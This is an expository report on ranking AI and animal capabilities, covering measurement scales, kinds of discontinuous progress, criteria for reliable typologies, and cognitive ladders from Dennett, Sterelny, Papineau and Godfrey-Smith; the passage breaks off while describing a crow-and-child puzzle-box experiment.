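# Graded typologies of AI capability: continuous scales and discrete levels, from rule-following to means-ends reasoning

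## What does it mean to grade a capability?

A graded typology of capability sorts systems into classes and ranks the classes from less to more capable. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have drawn up such rankings for animals, children and, more recently, computer programs. Many of these rankings are based on how flexibly a system fits its behaviour to circumstances. They place systems that follow a fixed rule at the bottom, systems that learn from reward higher, and systems that can work out a new means to an end higher still.

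A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it in much the same way and includes how competently the system does it. Capability is distinct from what a system tends to do. For example, a chatbot that refuses every request to write malware may still be able to write it.

Four systems can serve as examples. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set point and switches the heating on or off. A program that learns from reward tries moves in, for example, a simple video game and comes to favour those that raised its score. An older type of chess engine, with hand-written rules for judging positions, plays through possible continuations and picks the move with the best outcome it can force. A language model with tools takes a request in plain English, writes code, runs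 it, reads the error message and tries again.

The order just given isn't necessarily a ranking. The chess engine looks ahead but never learns, and the game-playing program learns but may never look ahead, so it isn't obvious which belongs higher. The language model is far broader than either, but the chess engine would probably still beat it at chess unless the language model had a chess engine among its tools.

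This report uses several terms from machine learning. A *model* is a program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions or text. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units in which numbers called weights set the strength of each connection. *Training* adjusts the weights using a very large number of examples. A *large language model* is trained on large amounts of text. At its core, it takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that might come next. *Training compute* is the amount of calculation used in training, which researchers usually count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Reinforcement learning* improves a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. A *benchmark*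 is a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. A *harness*, which Bengio and colleagues call scaffolding, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

Before anyone can rank systems by their capabilities, someone has to decide when a system has a capability at all. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They keep the quotation marks because they don't assume that models are agents. To apply the idea, an evaluator needs a set of queries and a condition for success. For the capability of adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair of such numbers and success is an output that equals their sum. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a more statistical definition, on which a capability is present when

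$$\mathbb{E}_{q,p}\,[\,m(q,p)\,] \ge \tau$$

Here $m$ is the model's score on question $q$ under prompt $p$, the left side is the average over many questions and prompts, and $\tau$ is a baseline. The average must stay clearly above the baseline and hold up under small changes of wording. The average can rise by tiny amounts, but the verdict is either yes or no, so setting $\tau$ creates a step even where the score has none.

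### Kinds of scale

In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science argued for seven years about whether anyone can measure human sensation. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, thought the argument was about what "measurement" means. He proposed four kinds of measurement, which differ in the comparisons one can carry out on the things being measured.

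| Scale | Comparison needed | Renumbering that loses nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | same or different | any swap of labels | numbers on football players |
| Ordinal | greater or less | any change that keeps the order | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | equal differences | multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | equal ratios | multiplying by a positive constant | length, weight |

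Each scale also needs the comparisons in all the rows above it. The third column can be used to check a claim. If a permitted renumbering can make the claim false, the claim was about the numerals, not the things they are assigned to.

Most level schemes for AI are ordinal, meaning that they only rank systems. Suppose someone renumbers a scheme's levels from 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 1, 5, 6 and 7. The order stays the same, but the top level changes from twice the second level to 1.4 times it. The ratio depends on the choice of numbers, so it doesn't measure how much more capable one system is than another.

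Averages have the same problem. Suppose one system reaches level 2 in each of three subjects, and another reaches levels 1, 2 and 4. The second system has the higher average under the old numbers (2.33 against 2) but the lower average under the new ones (4.33 against 5). The medians tie under both, which is why Stevens allows medians on an ordinal scale but, strictly speaking, not means.

An interval scale also lets us compare differences. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise as going from 20°C to 30°C, and this remains true in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. Anyone who claims that two successive models brought equal gains is assuming an interval scale. Such a scale still doesn't support ratios. We can't say that 20°C is "twice as hot" as 10°C, since 68 is not twice 50. Stevens thought that psychologists usually try to measure on interval scales and sometimes succeed,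 and people who build numerical indices of AI capability have much the same aim.

Only a ratio scale, which has a true zero, can support the claim that one system has twice the ability of another. Counts of correct answers are on a ratio scale, but treating them as measures of ability can mislead. A system that answers 40 questions correctly has given twice as many correct answers as one that answers 20, but it doesn't necessarily have twice the ability, because the extra 20 questions may have been much harder or easier than the rest.

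In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using Stevens's scheme to guide the design of statistical software, arguing that this ignores both the classical criticisms and several decades of work in data analysis. Stevens himself granted that averaging ranks often leads to fruitful results, and asked mainly for caution. The objection concerns the choice of statistics, though, and doesn't make "twice" meaningful when all we have is a ranking.

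The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which scratches which. Other methods measure hardness on a ratio scale, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. The kind of scale therefore depends on the measuring procedure as well as the attribute, so the fact that today's AI levels are only ranks is weak evidence that capability can only be ranked.

### Three meanings of "discontinuous"

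People who call progress in capability discontinuous may mean a change of mechanism (a difference in how a system produces its behaviour), a jump in performance (a steep rise in a score over a small increase in model size or training), or a jump over calendar time. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, defines the last kind in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* as an advance that pushes some measure well above what past progress would have predicted. The size of the jump is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. If the best score on a benchmark has risen by 3 points a year and a new system adds 12 points at once, the jump is four years. The choice of trend line is a matter of judgement, as AI Impacts acknowledges.

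Any of these can happen without the other two.

A system's mechanism can change without changing its test score. For example, one program could store the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and its replacement could add digit by digit and carry. Both would score 100 per cent on a test of adding two-digit numbers, and only a test with longer numbers would distinguish them.

Performance can jump as models get larger without any change of mechanism. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model scores only if it gets every step right. If four models, each twice the size of the last, get a single step right with probability 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, their chances of completing the task are about 1, 12, 36 and 82 per cent. The scores rise steeply with size, although the models may all work in the same way and each is only modestly better than the last at a single step. If a university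 laboratory trains these four models in one month, at sizes that companies passed years earlier, the best score in the world doesn't change, so there is no jump over time either.

More spending alone can make a score jump over calendar time. Suppose a score rises by the same number of points with every doubling of training compute, and developers have been doubling their compute once a year. If one developer then pays for six doublings at once, a single model gains six years' worth of points, even though the design is unchanged and the score still rises smoothly with compute. Something similar seems to have happened in shipbuilding when Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any ship before it.

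Jumps over time have precedents. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) lists ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once in at least one measure, along with 53 smaller or less robust cases. The list alone doesn't show how often jumps happen, because the project went looking for them. AI Impacts considers the base rate for large jumps extremely low and found no convincing argument that AI would be an exception, though it treats the question as open.

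### Four tests of a usable typology

A precisely defined set of grades can still be useless. One requirement for usefulness is that independent assessors put the same system in the same class. Raw percentages of agreement make a scheme look more reliable than it is when most systems fall into one class. If two assessors each put nine systems in ten at level 1 and the rest at level 2, at random, they will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Statisticians therefore divide the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance, and subtract the result from 1. In this example, agreement of 90 per cent gives 1 − 0.10/0.18, or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

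Loose definitions do badly on this test. For example, two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a language model with tools "learns from reward", because reinforcement learning may have shaped its weights before release, but the weights typically stay fixed while people use it.

The order should also be cumulative, so that any system with a higher ability has all the lower ones. The social scientist Louis Guttman, quoted in *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* (1998), showed in 1944 what such an order looks like in data. He drew a chart with a row for each type of person and a column for each possible answer, and marked the answers each type gave. He showed that yes-or-no attributes depend on a single quantity exactly when the rows and columns can be reordered so that the marks form a parallelogram.

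A strict ladder, on which a system has an ability only if it has every ability below it, can rule out most patterns of ability. If each ability is either present or absent, four abilities (A, B, C and D) allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns. A ladder with A at the bottom and D at the top allows only five: none, A, AB, ABC and ABCD. Each of the other eleven has a gap, as when a system has A and C but not B. For $n$ abilities, a ladder allows $n+1$ of the $2^n$ patterns, so with ten abilities it allows 11 of 1,024.

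Three of the systems described earlier can't all be placed on a single ladder of abilities without a gap. All three respond to the current input, which is all the thermostat does. The game-playing program also learns from reward, and the older chess engine also searches ahead. If learning ranks below search, the chess engine has a gap because it searches ahead without learning from reward. Ranking search below learning closes that gap but opens one in the game-playing program, which learns without searching ahead. A single system can only rule out particular orders. Ruling out every order takes two systems, each with an ability the other lacks.

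Real data rarely fit a ladder perfectly, so analysts measure how closely they fit. Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility is 1 minus the share of entries that are errors. A high value is weaker evidence of a ladder than it may seem. If all 16 patterns are equally common, there is no ladder, yet the coefficient is 0.80. The errors in a pattern are counted here as the fewest entries that would have to change to reach an allowed pattern. Five patterns need no change, nine need one, and two (BD and CD) need two, which makes 13 errors in 64 entries.

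Child psychologists have run this test on theory of mind, the understanding that other people have beliefs and wishes of their own. *The validity and scalability of the theory-of-mind scale* (2014) reports how 68 children between two and five years old did on a scale of five tasks. The tasks fitted a Rasch scale but not a Guttman scale. On a Rasch scale, every child is less likely to pass a harder task, but a child may still pass a hard task and fail an easier one, which a Guttman scale doesn't allow. A four-task version seemed better suited to a strict order at that age. The order can also differ between populations. *The influence of in-groups and out-groups on the theory-of-mind processing* describes a comparison by Wellman in which Chinese and American children passed all the tasks at similar ages but took two of the steps in a different order. We therefore can't assume, without checking,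 that an order found in one group of children also holds for software.

A system's grade should also predict its performance on new tasks. One could grade systems on half of a set of tasks, predict their results on the other half, and compare those predictions with ones from a simple baseline, such as the average score. If the grades do no better, they add nothing as predictors. How well a grade predicts depends largely on how closely the test resembles what it is meant to measure. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who claims he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If his examiners use only Yuan vases, his success is evidence for his claim only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in AI, where results before deployment often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. Benchmark questions can also leak into the training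 data, which inflates scores without a matching improvement on other tasks.

The last test is whether a placement stays the same when the benchmark or harness changes, which requires the assessor to specify what is being graded. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function alone and count everything else as background conditions, including the procedure that splits text into tokens. Even splitting the text in a non-standard way can sometimes raise performance. A model that fails at long multiplication on its own may succeed with a calculator, and a low score may mean only that nobody has found the right prompt. *The Master Key Hypothesis* separates capabilities that a model lacks from those that prompting or steering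 could still bring out.

A typology could grade each model together with one named harness, but those grades would no longer apply once the harness changed. It could instead grade each model by its best result under any harness, but every grade would then be provisional because someone might later write a better harness.

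## What lies between following a rule and means-ends reasoning?

Means-ends reasoning is choosing an action because one's causal knowledge implies that the action will achieve a goal, even if it has never brought a reward before. Papineau (2001), in *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning*, gives an example. He needs a haircut this morning because he won't have another chance for two weeks. The barber down the road will want to talk to him about philosophy, so he chooses one in Camden Town. The Underground will be crowded but the weather is good, so he decides to walk, which means eating breakfast straight away. He compares the consequences of several options and picks the one that best suits his purposes overall.

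A thermostat only applies one rule. Several authors have described levels between this kind of rule-following and means-ends reasoning, but their levels don't match.

### Feedback, trial and foresight

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published one of the earliest of these rankings in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They wanted one classification for both animals and machines, so they looked only at what an object does in relation to its surroundings and ignored how it works inside.

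"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies behaviour through a series of two-way divisions. Active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy, is either purposeful (directed at a goal) or not. Purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback. A frog striking at a fly doesn't use what it sees to correct the movement once the strike has begun, whereas a torpedo that homes in on a ship corrects its course all the way. Behaviour with feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba simply follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be.

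Rosenblueth and colleagues also divided prediction into orders. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction because it has to extrapolate only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires a second-order prediction because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. They thought rats and dogs probably can't make third- or fourth-order predictions, and suggested that this limit might be part of the discontinuity between humans and other mammals. Their classification doesn't include learning, so a torpedo that has never learned anything can rank as high as an animal that has.

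Learning matters much more in the ladder that the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes in *Kinds of Minds*, which sorts creatures by how they get rid of bad moves. A Darwinian creature has fixed responses, and natural selection weeds out the bad ones by killing the creatures that have them. A Skinnerian creature (after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner) tries different actions and repeats those that brought a reward, which works well as long as an early mistake isn't fatal. A Popperian creature first tests actions in its head, against an internal model of the world, and drops the worst of them. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said this kind of foresight lets our hypotheses die in our place. A Gregorian creature (after the psychologist Richard Gregory) also uses thinking tools from its culture, above all words.

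Suppose a new and mildly poisonous berry appears in a wood. Among Darwinian creatures, those born with a taste for it leave fewer offspring, and after many generations few eat it. A Skinnerian creature eats it, feels sick and avoids it from then on. A Popperian creature that knows that similar berries are harmful can foresee the sickness and avoid this one, and a Gregorian creature can read a warning sign. In *Towers and Trees*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) starts from an earlier paper by Dennett and asks whether inventions like these have a natural order, given that evolution branches.

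### From a single cue to something like a belief

In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny grades animals by what they can register about their surroundings and what they can do with the information. The simplest level is a detection system, which triggers one behaviour in response to one cue. Spurrett's *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* repeats Sterelny's example of the cockroach, which has hair cells on its head that respond to gusts of air and make it run. Predators cause these gusts often enough that running benefits the cockroach.

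A detection system works well only where simple cues reliably accompany the things that matter, and some animals make cues less reliable by producing misleading signals. Chappell (2005), in *What Behaviour is About*, describes ants that clear corpses from the nest by responding to oleic acid, a chemical that forms in decaying bodies. If an experimenter daubs the acid on a live ant, its nest-mates drag it out too, however much it struggles, because they have no second cue to reveal the mistake.

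Sterelny describes two improvements on this. The first, robust tracking, means responding to several cues together. Chappell imagines ants that become suspicious of oleic acid after a few such episodes and check for other signs of death before removing a body. The second, response breadth, means having more than one possible response to the same thing. Either improvement can exist without the other. A fire alarm that combines a smoke sensor with a heat sensor tracks fire fairly robustly but can only make a noise. A porch sensor that rings a chime by day and turns on a lamp at night has two responses to a single cue.

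Sterelny says that an animal with both improvements has a *decoupled representation*, a fairly lasting internal state that draws on several sources of information and can help guide more than one behaviour. He also calls such states belief-like, because a belief isn't tied to a single action either. Someone who believes that it's raining may take an umbrella, stay at home or bring in the washing. A robot vacuum cleaner's map of a flat is a rough artificial counterpart if the robot builds it from a camera and a bump sensor and uses it both to plan its cleaning and to return to its charging dock.

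In *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, a review of Sterelny's book, Papineau (2004) agrees that decoupling was a crucial stage but doubts that response breadth is the right way to identify it. Sterelny's example is a vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle and may then hide, get ready to fight or just become more alert. One could equally say that the monkey perceives three different things (an eagle far away, one in the middle distance and one about to strike) and has one fixed response to each. On that description the breadth disappears, although the monkey's behaviour is unchanged.

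Papineau instead counts a representation as decoupled when it leads to different responses under different motives. An animal that sees a fruit tree may climb it when hungry and lie in its shade when hot. Describing the perception more finely doesn't remove this difference, because the animal can see exactly the same thing on both occasions. Frogs seem to fail the test. They use one kind of visual information for catching prey, another for avoiding obstacles and another for escaping threats, and damage to their visual system can disrupt one of these abilities without affecting the others.

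How an animal is classified depends heavily on the criterion. Sterelny conjectures that truly decoupled representations may have appeared only when great apes began tracking what others were thinking. By Papineau's criterion, they are probably much more common, and even rats probably have them.

Sterelny makes a similar distinction between drives and preferences. He holds that a drive such as thirst helps regulate the body's internal state, while a preference is directed at a change in the outside world, such as a new roof on one's house. He thinks preferences may have arisen only in the human lineage. Papineau finds this distinction less clear too, because the male sex drive, which is as basic as any, is already directed at a result outside the animal's body.

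### Circumstances, needs and learning

Papineau's own ladder in *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* is the easiest to apply to a machine, because each grade is a rule for producing behaviour. In the table, C stands for circumstances, D for a need and R for a response. The first five rows are his grades, and the last puts means-ends reasoning into the same form. The examples of artificial systems don't come from Papineau.

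| Grade | Rule | What it adds | Artificial example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotomata | Do R | (starting point) | a lighthouse lamp that never stops turning |
| Opportunists | If C, do R | R waits for suitable circumstances | a door that opens when someone approaches |
| Needers | If C and D, do R | R also waits for a need | a robot vacuum cleaner that docks when it detects its dock and its battery is low |
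| Choosers | If $C_i$ and $D_i$, do $R_i$, when $D_i$ is the strongest need | a way to settle conflicts between needs | the same cleaner with a second need, to empty its dustbin |
| Learners | The Chooser's rule, once experience has shown that $R_i$ in $C_i$ brings reward when $D_i$ is active | rules that come from the individual's own history | a program that learns a video game from its score |
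| Means-ends reasoners | If known causes together imply that R in C will satisfy D, do R | rules derived from separate facts | a route planner that joins up roads into a route nobody has driven |

Monotomata waste effort because they do R even when it can't achieve anything. Opportunists avoid this, but they still act when they have nothing to gain. *Instinctive Reactions*, a text on built-in "if–do" rules, points out that a rule like "if you see food, eat it" would make people eat all the food they saw. Similar rules would make them sit on every chair and get stuck turning light switches on and off. Adding a need to the condition solves the problem.

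It isn't always obvious whether a condition is a circumstance or a need. One assessor could call the cold around a thermostat a circumstance and grade the device as an Opportunist, while another could call it a need for warmth and grade it as a Needer. A reasonable test is whether the need can change while the circumstances stay the same. The robot cleaner can detect its dock with a full battery or an empty one, and it behaves differently in each case. A simple thermostat has only one reading to go on, so it is better classed as an Opportunist.

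When Needers have more than one need, their rules can conflict. A hungry and thirsty animal with food to its left and water to its right meets the conditions of two rules but can't follow both at once. Choosers compare their needs and act on the strongest.

A Learner acquires at least some of its rules from the results of its own behaviour, whereas a Chooser's rules come from evolution or a designer. Papineau, in *Human Minds*, stresses that the structure of the rule stays the same. Whether an animal presses a lever when hungry because of its genes or its training, it has a disposition to do R in C when it has need D. Spurrett adds that a program can learn from reward without representing how its surroundings work.

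Papineau thinks that animals with much simpler rules already have a kind of causal knowledge, so on his view the top grade adds the ability to combine one causal fact with another. Suppose a fish feeds in certain conditions when it is hungry, because its ancestors got food that way. Its disposition does its biological job only if that behaviour produces food in those conditions, so Papineau counts the disposition as representing that causal fact. Some would object that this is only know-how, since the fish has nothing like a sentence in its head. He replies that the disposition must have some physical basis, which combines with a drive and a perception to produce behaviour, much as premises combine to yield a conclusion.

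### The apple tree

Papineau's example in *Human Minds* is a primate with two dispositions. In the form used above, they are:

- If there is an apple tree and you are hungry, shake it.
- If there are apples to hand and a predator threatens you, throw them.

Together, the two rules contain the information that shaking trees produces apples and that throwing apples repels predators. Suppose a leopard appears when the primate has just eaten and is standing under an apple tree with no apples to hand. The primate should shake the tree to get apples to throw. But the first rule requires hunger and the second requires apples, so neither applies, and the primate has no way to combine the information in them.

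It makes no difference whether the rules are innate or learned. An animal that had learned through rewards to shake trees when hungry and to throw apples when threatened would be stuck in the same way, since nothing has linked the sight of a predator to shaking trees. Natural selection could supply the missing rule only if some of the primate's ancestors had happened to shake trees when threatened and had survived because of it, and learning could supply it only if the animal itself had once happened to do so and benefited.

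The number of rules needed grows quickly. Suppose an animal has six ways of getting apples and five uses for them. That is only 11 facts, but the animal would need 30 separate rules to cover every combination. A means-ends reasoner could derive the 30 rules from the 11 facts. If it then learned a seventh way of getting apples, that one new fact would let it derive five more rules.

Papineau complicates this in a footnote, noting that animals can come to want things they have experienced on the way to a reward. Suppose hunger has led the primate to want apples at hand, and it has learned to shake trees when it wants them. If the sight of a predator triggers the same desire, the primate will shake the tree after all. In another footnote, he describes an innate version, in which evolution has separately given a primate the desire for apples when threatened and the habit of shaking trees when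 it wants apples. This primate would shake the tree on seeing a predator even if none of its ancestors had done so.

In both versions every rule has the form "if C and D, do R". The only change is that one of the needs is now an intermediate goal, having apples, which several other needs can trigger. So a small addition at a lower grade can produce some of the behaviour expected of a higher one, but only for combinations that pass through a shared intermediate goal.

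### Telling the grades apart

An experimenter can find out which rule an animal follows by changing one condition and keeping the rest the same. In a simple case from Papineau's review of Sterelny, a rat has learned to press a lever when a bell rings, and pressing has brought it food. If the rat has only learned to link the bell with pressing (stimulus-response learning), it will press when it hears the bell even if it is full. If it has also learned that pressing brings food (response-outcome learning), it will press only when it is hungry.

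That test can't distinguish a rat that expects a particular food from one that follows the rule "if there is a lever and you are hungry, press". Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to do so in 1981, called *outcome devaluation*. Their rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food and received another kind whether they pressed or not. The experimenters then made one of the foods unattractive by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats feel ill. For some rats this was the food they had earned, and for others it was the free food. They then returned the lever for the test, but pressing it no longer produced food.

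The rats that had come to dislike the food they earned by pressing the lever pressed it less than the others did. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. Pressing brought no food during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that the lever now led to something nasty. A rat that simply pressed when hungry would have kept pressing as before, because it was still hungry and its pressing had never led to anything bad. The rats must therefore have stored some information about which food the lever produced.

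Dickinson and Bernard Balleine later used a gentler version. Rats learned two actions, each of which earned a different food, and then ate as much as they wanted of one of the foods. Given a choice between the actions, again with no food on offer, they favoured the one that had earned the food they hadn't just eaten, whereas a general loss of appetite would have reduced both actions.

Adams also found that the effect could disappear after long training, so that rats kept pressing for a food they would no longer eat. The same rat may therefore press early in training because of what it expects to get, and later out of habit. This makes it hard to give an animal a single grade, since the grade seems to belong to a particular behaviour at a particular time.

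Devaluation experiments show that rats can combine a remembered outcome with its current value, but not that they can use an old action for a new purpose, which the apple-tree primate fails to do. *Human Minds* describes an experiment by Dickinson and a colleague that comes closer to showing this. While hungry but not thirsty, rats learned that pressing a lever produced dry food pellets and pulling a chain produced a sugar solution. Both satisfied hunger, but only the solution quenched thirst. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty.

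The rats didn't switch to the chain straight away. But once they had drunk the sugar solution while thirsty, even somewhere quite different from the experimental apparatus, they went for the chain when they returned, though neither they nor their ancestors had ever quenched a thirst by pulling one.

Dickinson concludes that the rats reason with something like sentences. In his view, they know that the chain produces sugar solution, learn that sugar solution quenches thirst, and infer that pulling the chain will quench their thirst. Papineau agrees that this is an inference but thinks two dispositions are enough to explain it. After training, the rats tend to pull the chain when they want sugar solution. After drinking it while thirsty, they tend to want it when they are thirsty. Together, these dispositions make a thirsty rat pull the chain, just as the shared desire for apples would make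 the threatened primate shake the tree.

The delay is evidence against crediting the rats with much reasoning. They had already drunk the solution many times, and a person who knew that it was a liquid would probably have tried the chain at once. The rats first had to find out for themselves that the solution quenched thirst. This fits Papineau's account well. It doesn't refute Dickinson's, since a rat that reasons in something like sentences might still lack that premise.

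Some researchers think psychologists shouldn't have to choose between these kinds of explanation. In *Rational or associative?*, Papineau and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argue that the contrast between "associative" and "rational" accounts of animal behaviour is unclear and distracts from the question of which abilities each animal has. In *Simple Minds* (2011), Heyes defends associative learning as a serious candidate explanation but doesn't assume it is correct.

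The rats were already familiar with pulling the chain, even if they had a new reason to do it. A harder test would require an action the animal has never performed. *Instrumental Reasoning in Nonhuman Animals* (Camp and Shupe, 2017) mentions a troop of about 1,000 rhesus monkeys in which observers found one, known as 84J, that could open the local coconuts. It carried them to a concrete dock, the hardest flat surface on the island, and threw them down with a distinctive toss.

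This may be means-ends reasoning, but 84J could also have dropped a coconut on the dock by accident, enjoyed the result and improved its technique from there, which would make it a Learner. To tell which, someone would have to know what the monkey had done before and watch its first attempt. Papineau (2001), in *The Evolution of means-End Cognition; Why Animals Cannot Think*, claims that animals use only means that they or their ancestors have used to the same end before. He later gave up this dividing line.

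### Selection and representation

The ladders all start with behaviour that is fixed or depends on very little. At higher levels, the response depends on more, such as feedback, needs, past rewards or a forecast. The ladders differ in what they rank. Dennett's ladder and Papineau's five grades are mainly about how behaviour is selected. Sterelny's is about what an animal represents and how many uses it has for the information. Rosenblueth and colleagues classified behaviour by how it is directed at a goal, without considering inner workings.

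As a result, the schemes can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. The 1943 scheme ranks a thermostat above a frog striking at a fly, because the thermostat uses feedback and the strike doesn't. If the frog strikes only when it is hungry, Papineau's grades put it above the thermostat, because the frog is then a Needer and the thermostat is an Opportunist. Neither scheme provides a way to decide whether correcting a movement matters more than having a motive for it, which a single overall ranking would require. Maier (1964), in *Principles of Animal Psychology*, accepts that animals differ in kind as well as in degree but doesn't rank types of behaviour in a single order.

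Ladders that rank agents by how they select actions are also easier to test than ladders that rank them by their representations. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, points out that an agent can try one means, fail, and try another to the same end, and an observer can see this without knowing what the agent represents. Dickinson and Papineau agree about what the thirsty rats did, and even that it was an inference, but they disagree about whether the rats used sentence-like representations. A ladder based on action selection could give the rats one grade despite this disagreement. If it reserved a higher grade for sentence-like representations, the rats' grade would depend on which of the two is right, and the chain-pulling isn't evidence for either view over the other because both predict it.

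## Do the grades come in one fixed order?

A ladder that uses a single criterion can still fail, because its abilities may not build on one another. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, asks which of them do. He begins with Dennett's ladder, which runs from fixed responses through trial and error and foresight to culture. The psychologists Russell Gray and Alex Taylor had worried that any such "tower" owes too much to the *scala naturae*, the old idea that all living things form a single line from lowest to highest, whereas evolution produces a branching tree.

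Godfrey-Smith points out that abilities can form a tower even when they evolve on a branching tree. Suppose one ability appears early, and another appears later on several branches that already have the first. Every animal with the later ability will then also have the early one, unless its lineage has lost it. This is the cumulative order that Guttman described, and it can hold however much the tree branches.

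### Two kinds of learning

Dennett's ladder goes straight from fixed responses to trial and error. Godfrey-Smith puts another grade between them for *classical conditioning*, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. Pavlov's dogs regularly heard a bell before food arrived and came to respond to the bell as they had responded to food. Nothing they did brought the food, so this isn't trial and error. The next grade up is trial-and-error learning, which psychologists call *instrumental learning*.

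His evidence comes mainly from a chart in *Invertebrate learning and cognition* (2013), by Perry, Barron and Cheng, which records the kinds of learning that researchers have found in each group of animals. Classical conditioning has been found in almost all groups of animals with a left and a right side, including a nematode worm with only 302 neurons. Instrumental learning has been found in fewer groups. Bees, crabs and crickets show it, but there are no reports of it in spiders or wasps, although both can learn by classical conditioning. On this chart, every animal with instrumental learning also has classical conditioning, but many have only classical conditioning.

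Godfrey-Smith sees no reason in principle why an animal couldn't have instrumental learning alone. The nesting may just reflect how much machinery each kind needs. Three neurons are enough for a simple form of classical conditioning. Suppose neuron A responds to food and makes neuron C fire, which starts the animal feeding. Neuron B responds to a bell and has only a weak link to C. If the bell and the food keep coming together, B and C will often fire together, which strengthens their link until the bell alone makes C fire. Instrumental learning is more demanding because the animal has to register what its action led to and adjust its later behaviour.

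Some specialists doubt that the two kinds of learning are distinct. A rat that presses a lever for food may have learned that the experience of pressing predicts food, just as a bell can predict it. Godfrey-Smith replies that such a prediction would make the rat expect food whenever the lever went down, but would give it no reason to press. He accepts that some cases are borderline, such as nematodes that avoid a food that has made them ill and sea anemones that become less bold after losing a fight.

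A blank on the chart doesn't prove that an animal lacks the ability. The experimenters may have used the wrong stimuli, or nobody may have published the negative result. Godfrey-Smith treats some blanks as provisional evidence that the ability is absent, since in a well-studied animal someone would probably have reported such an interesting ability.

An undiscovered exception to the nesting would have to come from the few groups with no reported classical conditioning, such as millipedes and barnacles. If spiders turned out to have instrumental learning, the nesting would still hold, because they already have classical conditioning.

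### Beyond trial and error

Godfrey-Smith thinks the tower probably becomes a network above instrumental learning. He describes five further abilities and names most of them after people who studied something similar.

| Name | Ability | Likely or possible examples |
|---|---|---|
| Carnapian | using abstract relations such as "larger than" | bees |
| Pearlian | seeing a cause at work and then producing the effect oneself | humans |
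| Mimetic | copying what others do | stingrays, red-footed tortoises, perhaps octopuses |
| Tolmanian | using an inner map | rats, honeybees, perhaps octopuses |
| Popperian | testing an action in the head before trying it | humans, possibly some other mammals and birds |

Bees that had learned to choose the larger of two shapes could apply the rule to a new pair, even when the smaller shape looked more like the one that had earned them a reward in training.

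Causal reasoning seems to differ from both classical conditioning and instrumental learning. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. With classical conditioning, it can learn to expect fruit when the wind blows. With instrumental learning, it can learn to shake branches for fruit, but only after it has happened to shake one. A Pearlian creature, which reasons causally, can work out from watching the wind that shaking the branch will bring down fruit, even if it has never shaken one before.

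Copying doesn't clearly rank above or below trial and error. In a model that Alan Rogers published in 1989, which strategy is better depends on how many others are using it. Learners lose some fitness by trying things out, and copiers avoid this loss by doing what those around them do, so copiers do well while they are rare. Once they are common, they mostly copy one another, and their behaviour is often out of date when the environment changes. The population settles into a mixture of learners and copiers, with the same average fitness as a population of learners alone.

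The Popperian ability may build on one or several of the others. How common it is depends on how it is defined. Dennett sometimes calls any animal Popperian if it uses information from its surroundings to filter which actions it tries, which would include fish. Godfrey-Smith objects that classical conditioning would then be enough, and reserves the term for animals that can assess the consequences of an action internally.

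Godfrey-Smith suggests, as a possible picture, that bees can map, abstract and copy but lack a rich notion of cause, that octopuses can map and copy, and that stingrays and tortoises can at least copy. These examples alone are consistent with a ladder in which copying comes first, then mapping, then abstraction. The case for a network rests more on the lack of any obvious reason why one ability should require another, and on signs that some of them evolved several times in separate lineages. Godfrey-Smith allows that a single innovation might underlie several of the branches. Heyes, for example, argues that much social learning is ordinary associative learning in a social setting.

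### Crows and two-year-olds

Better evidence for branching would be two kinds of animal, each with an ability that the other lacks. New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild, and young children may be such a pair.

Taylor, Cheke and colleagues (2014), in *Of babies and birds*, gave crows and children a clear plastic box with six holes. Inside, a reward lay on a platform that turned when a small block fell onto it, dropping the reward out of the box. The reward was meat for the crows and a marble to play with for the children.

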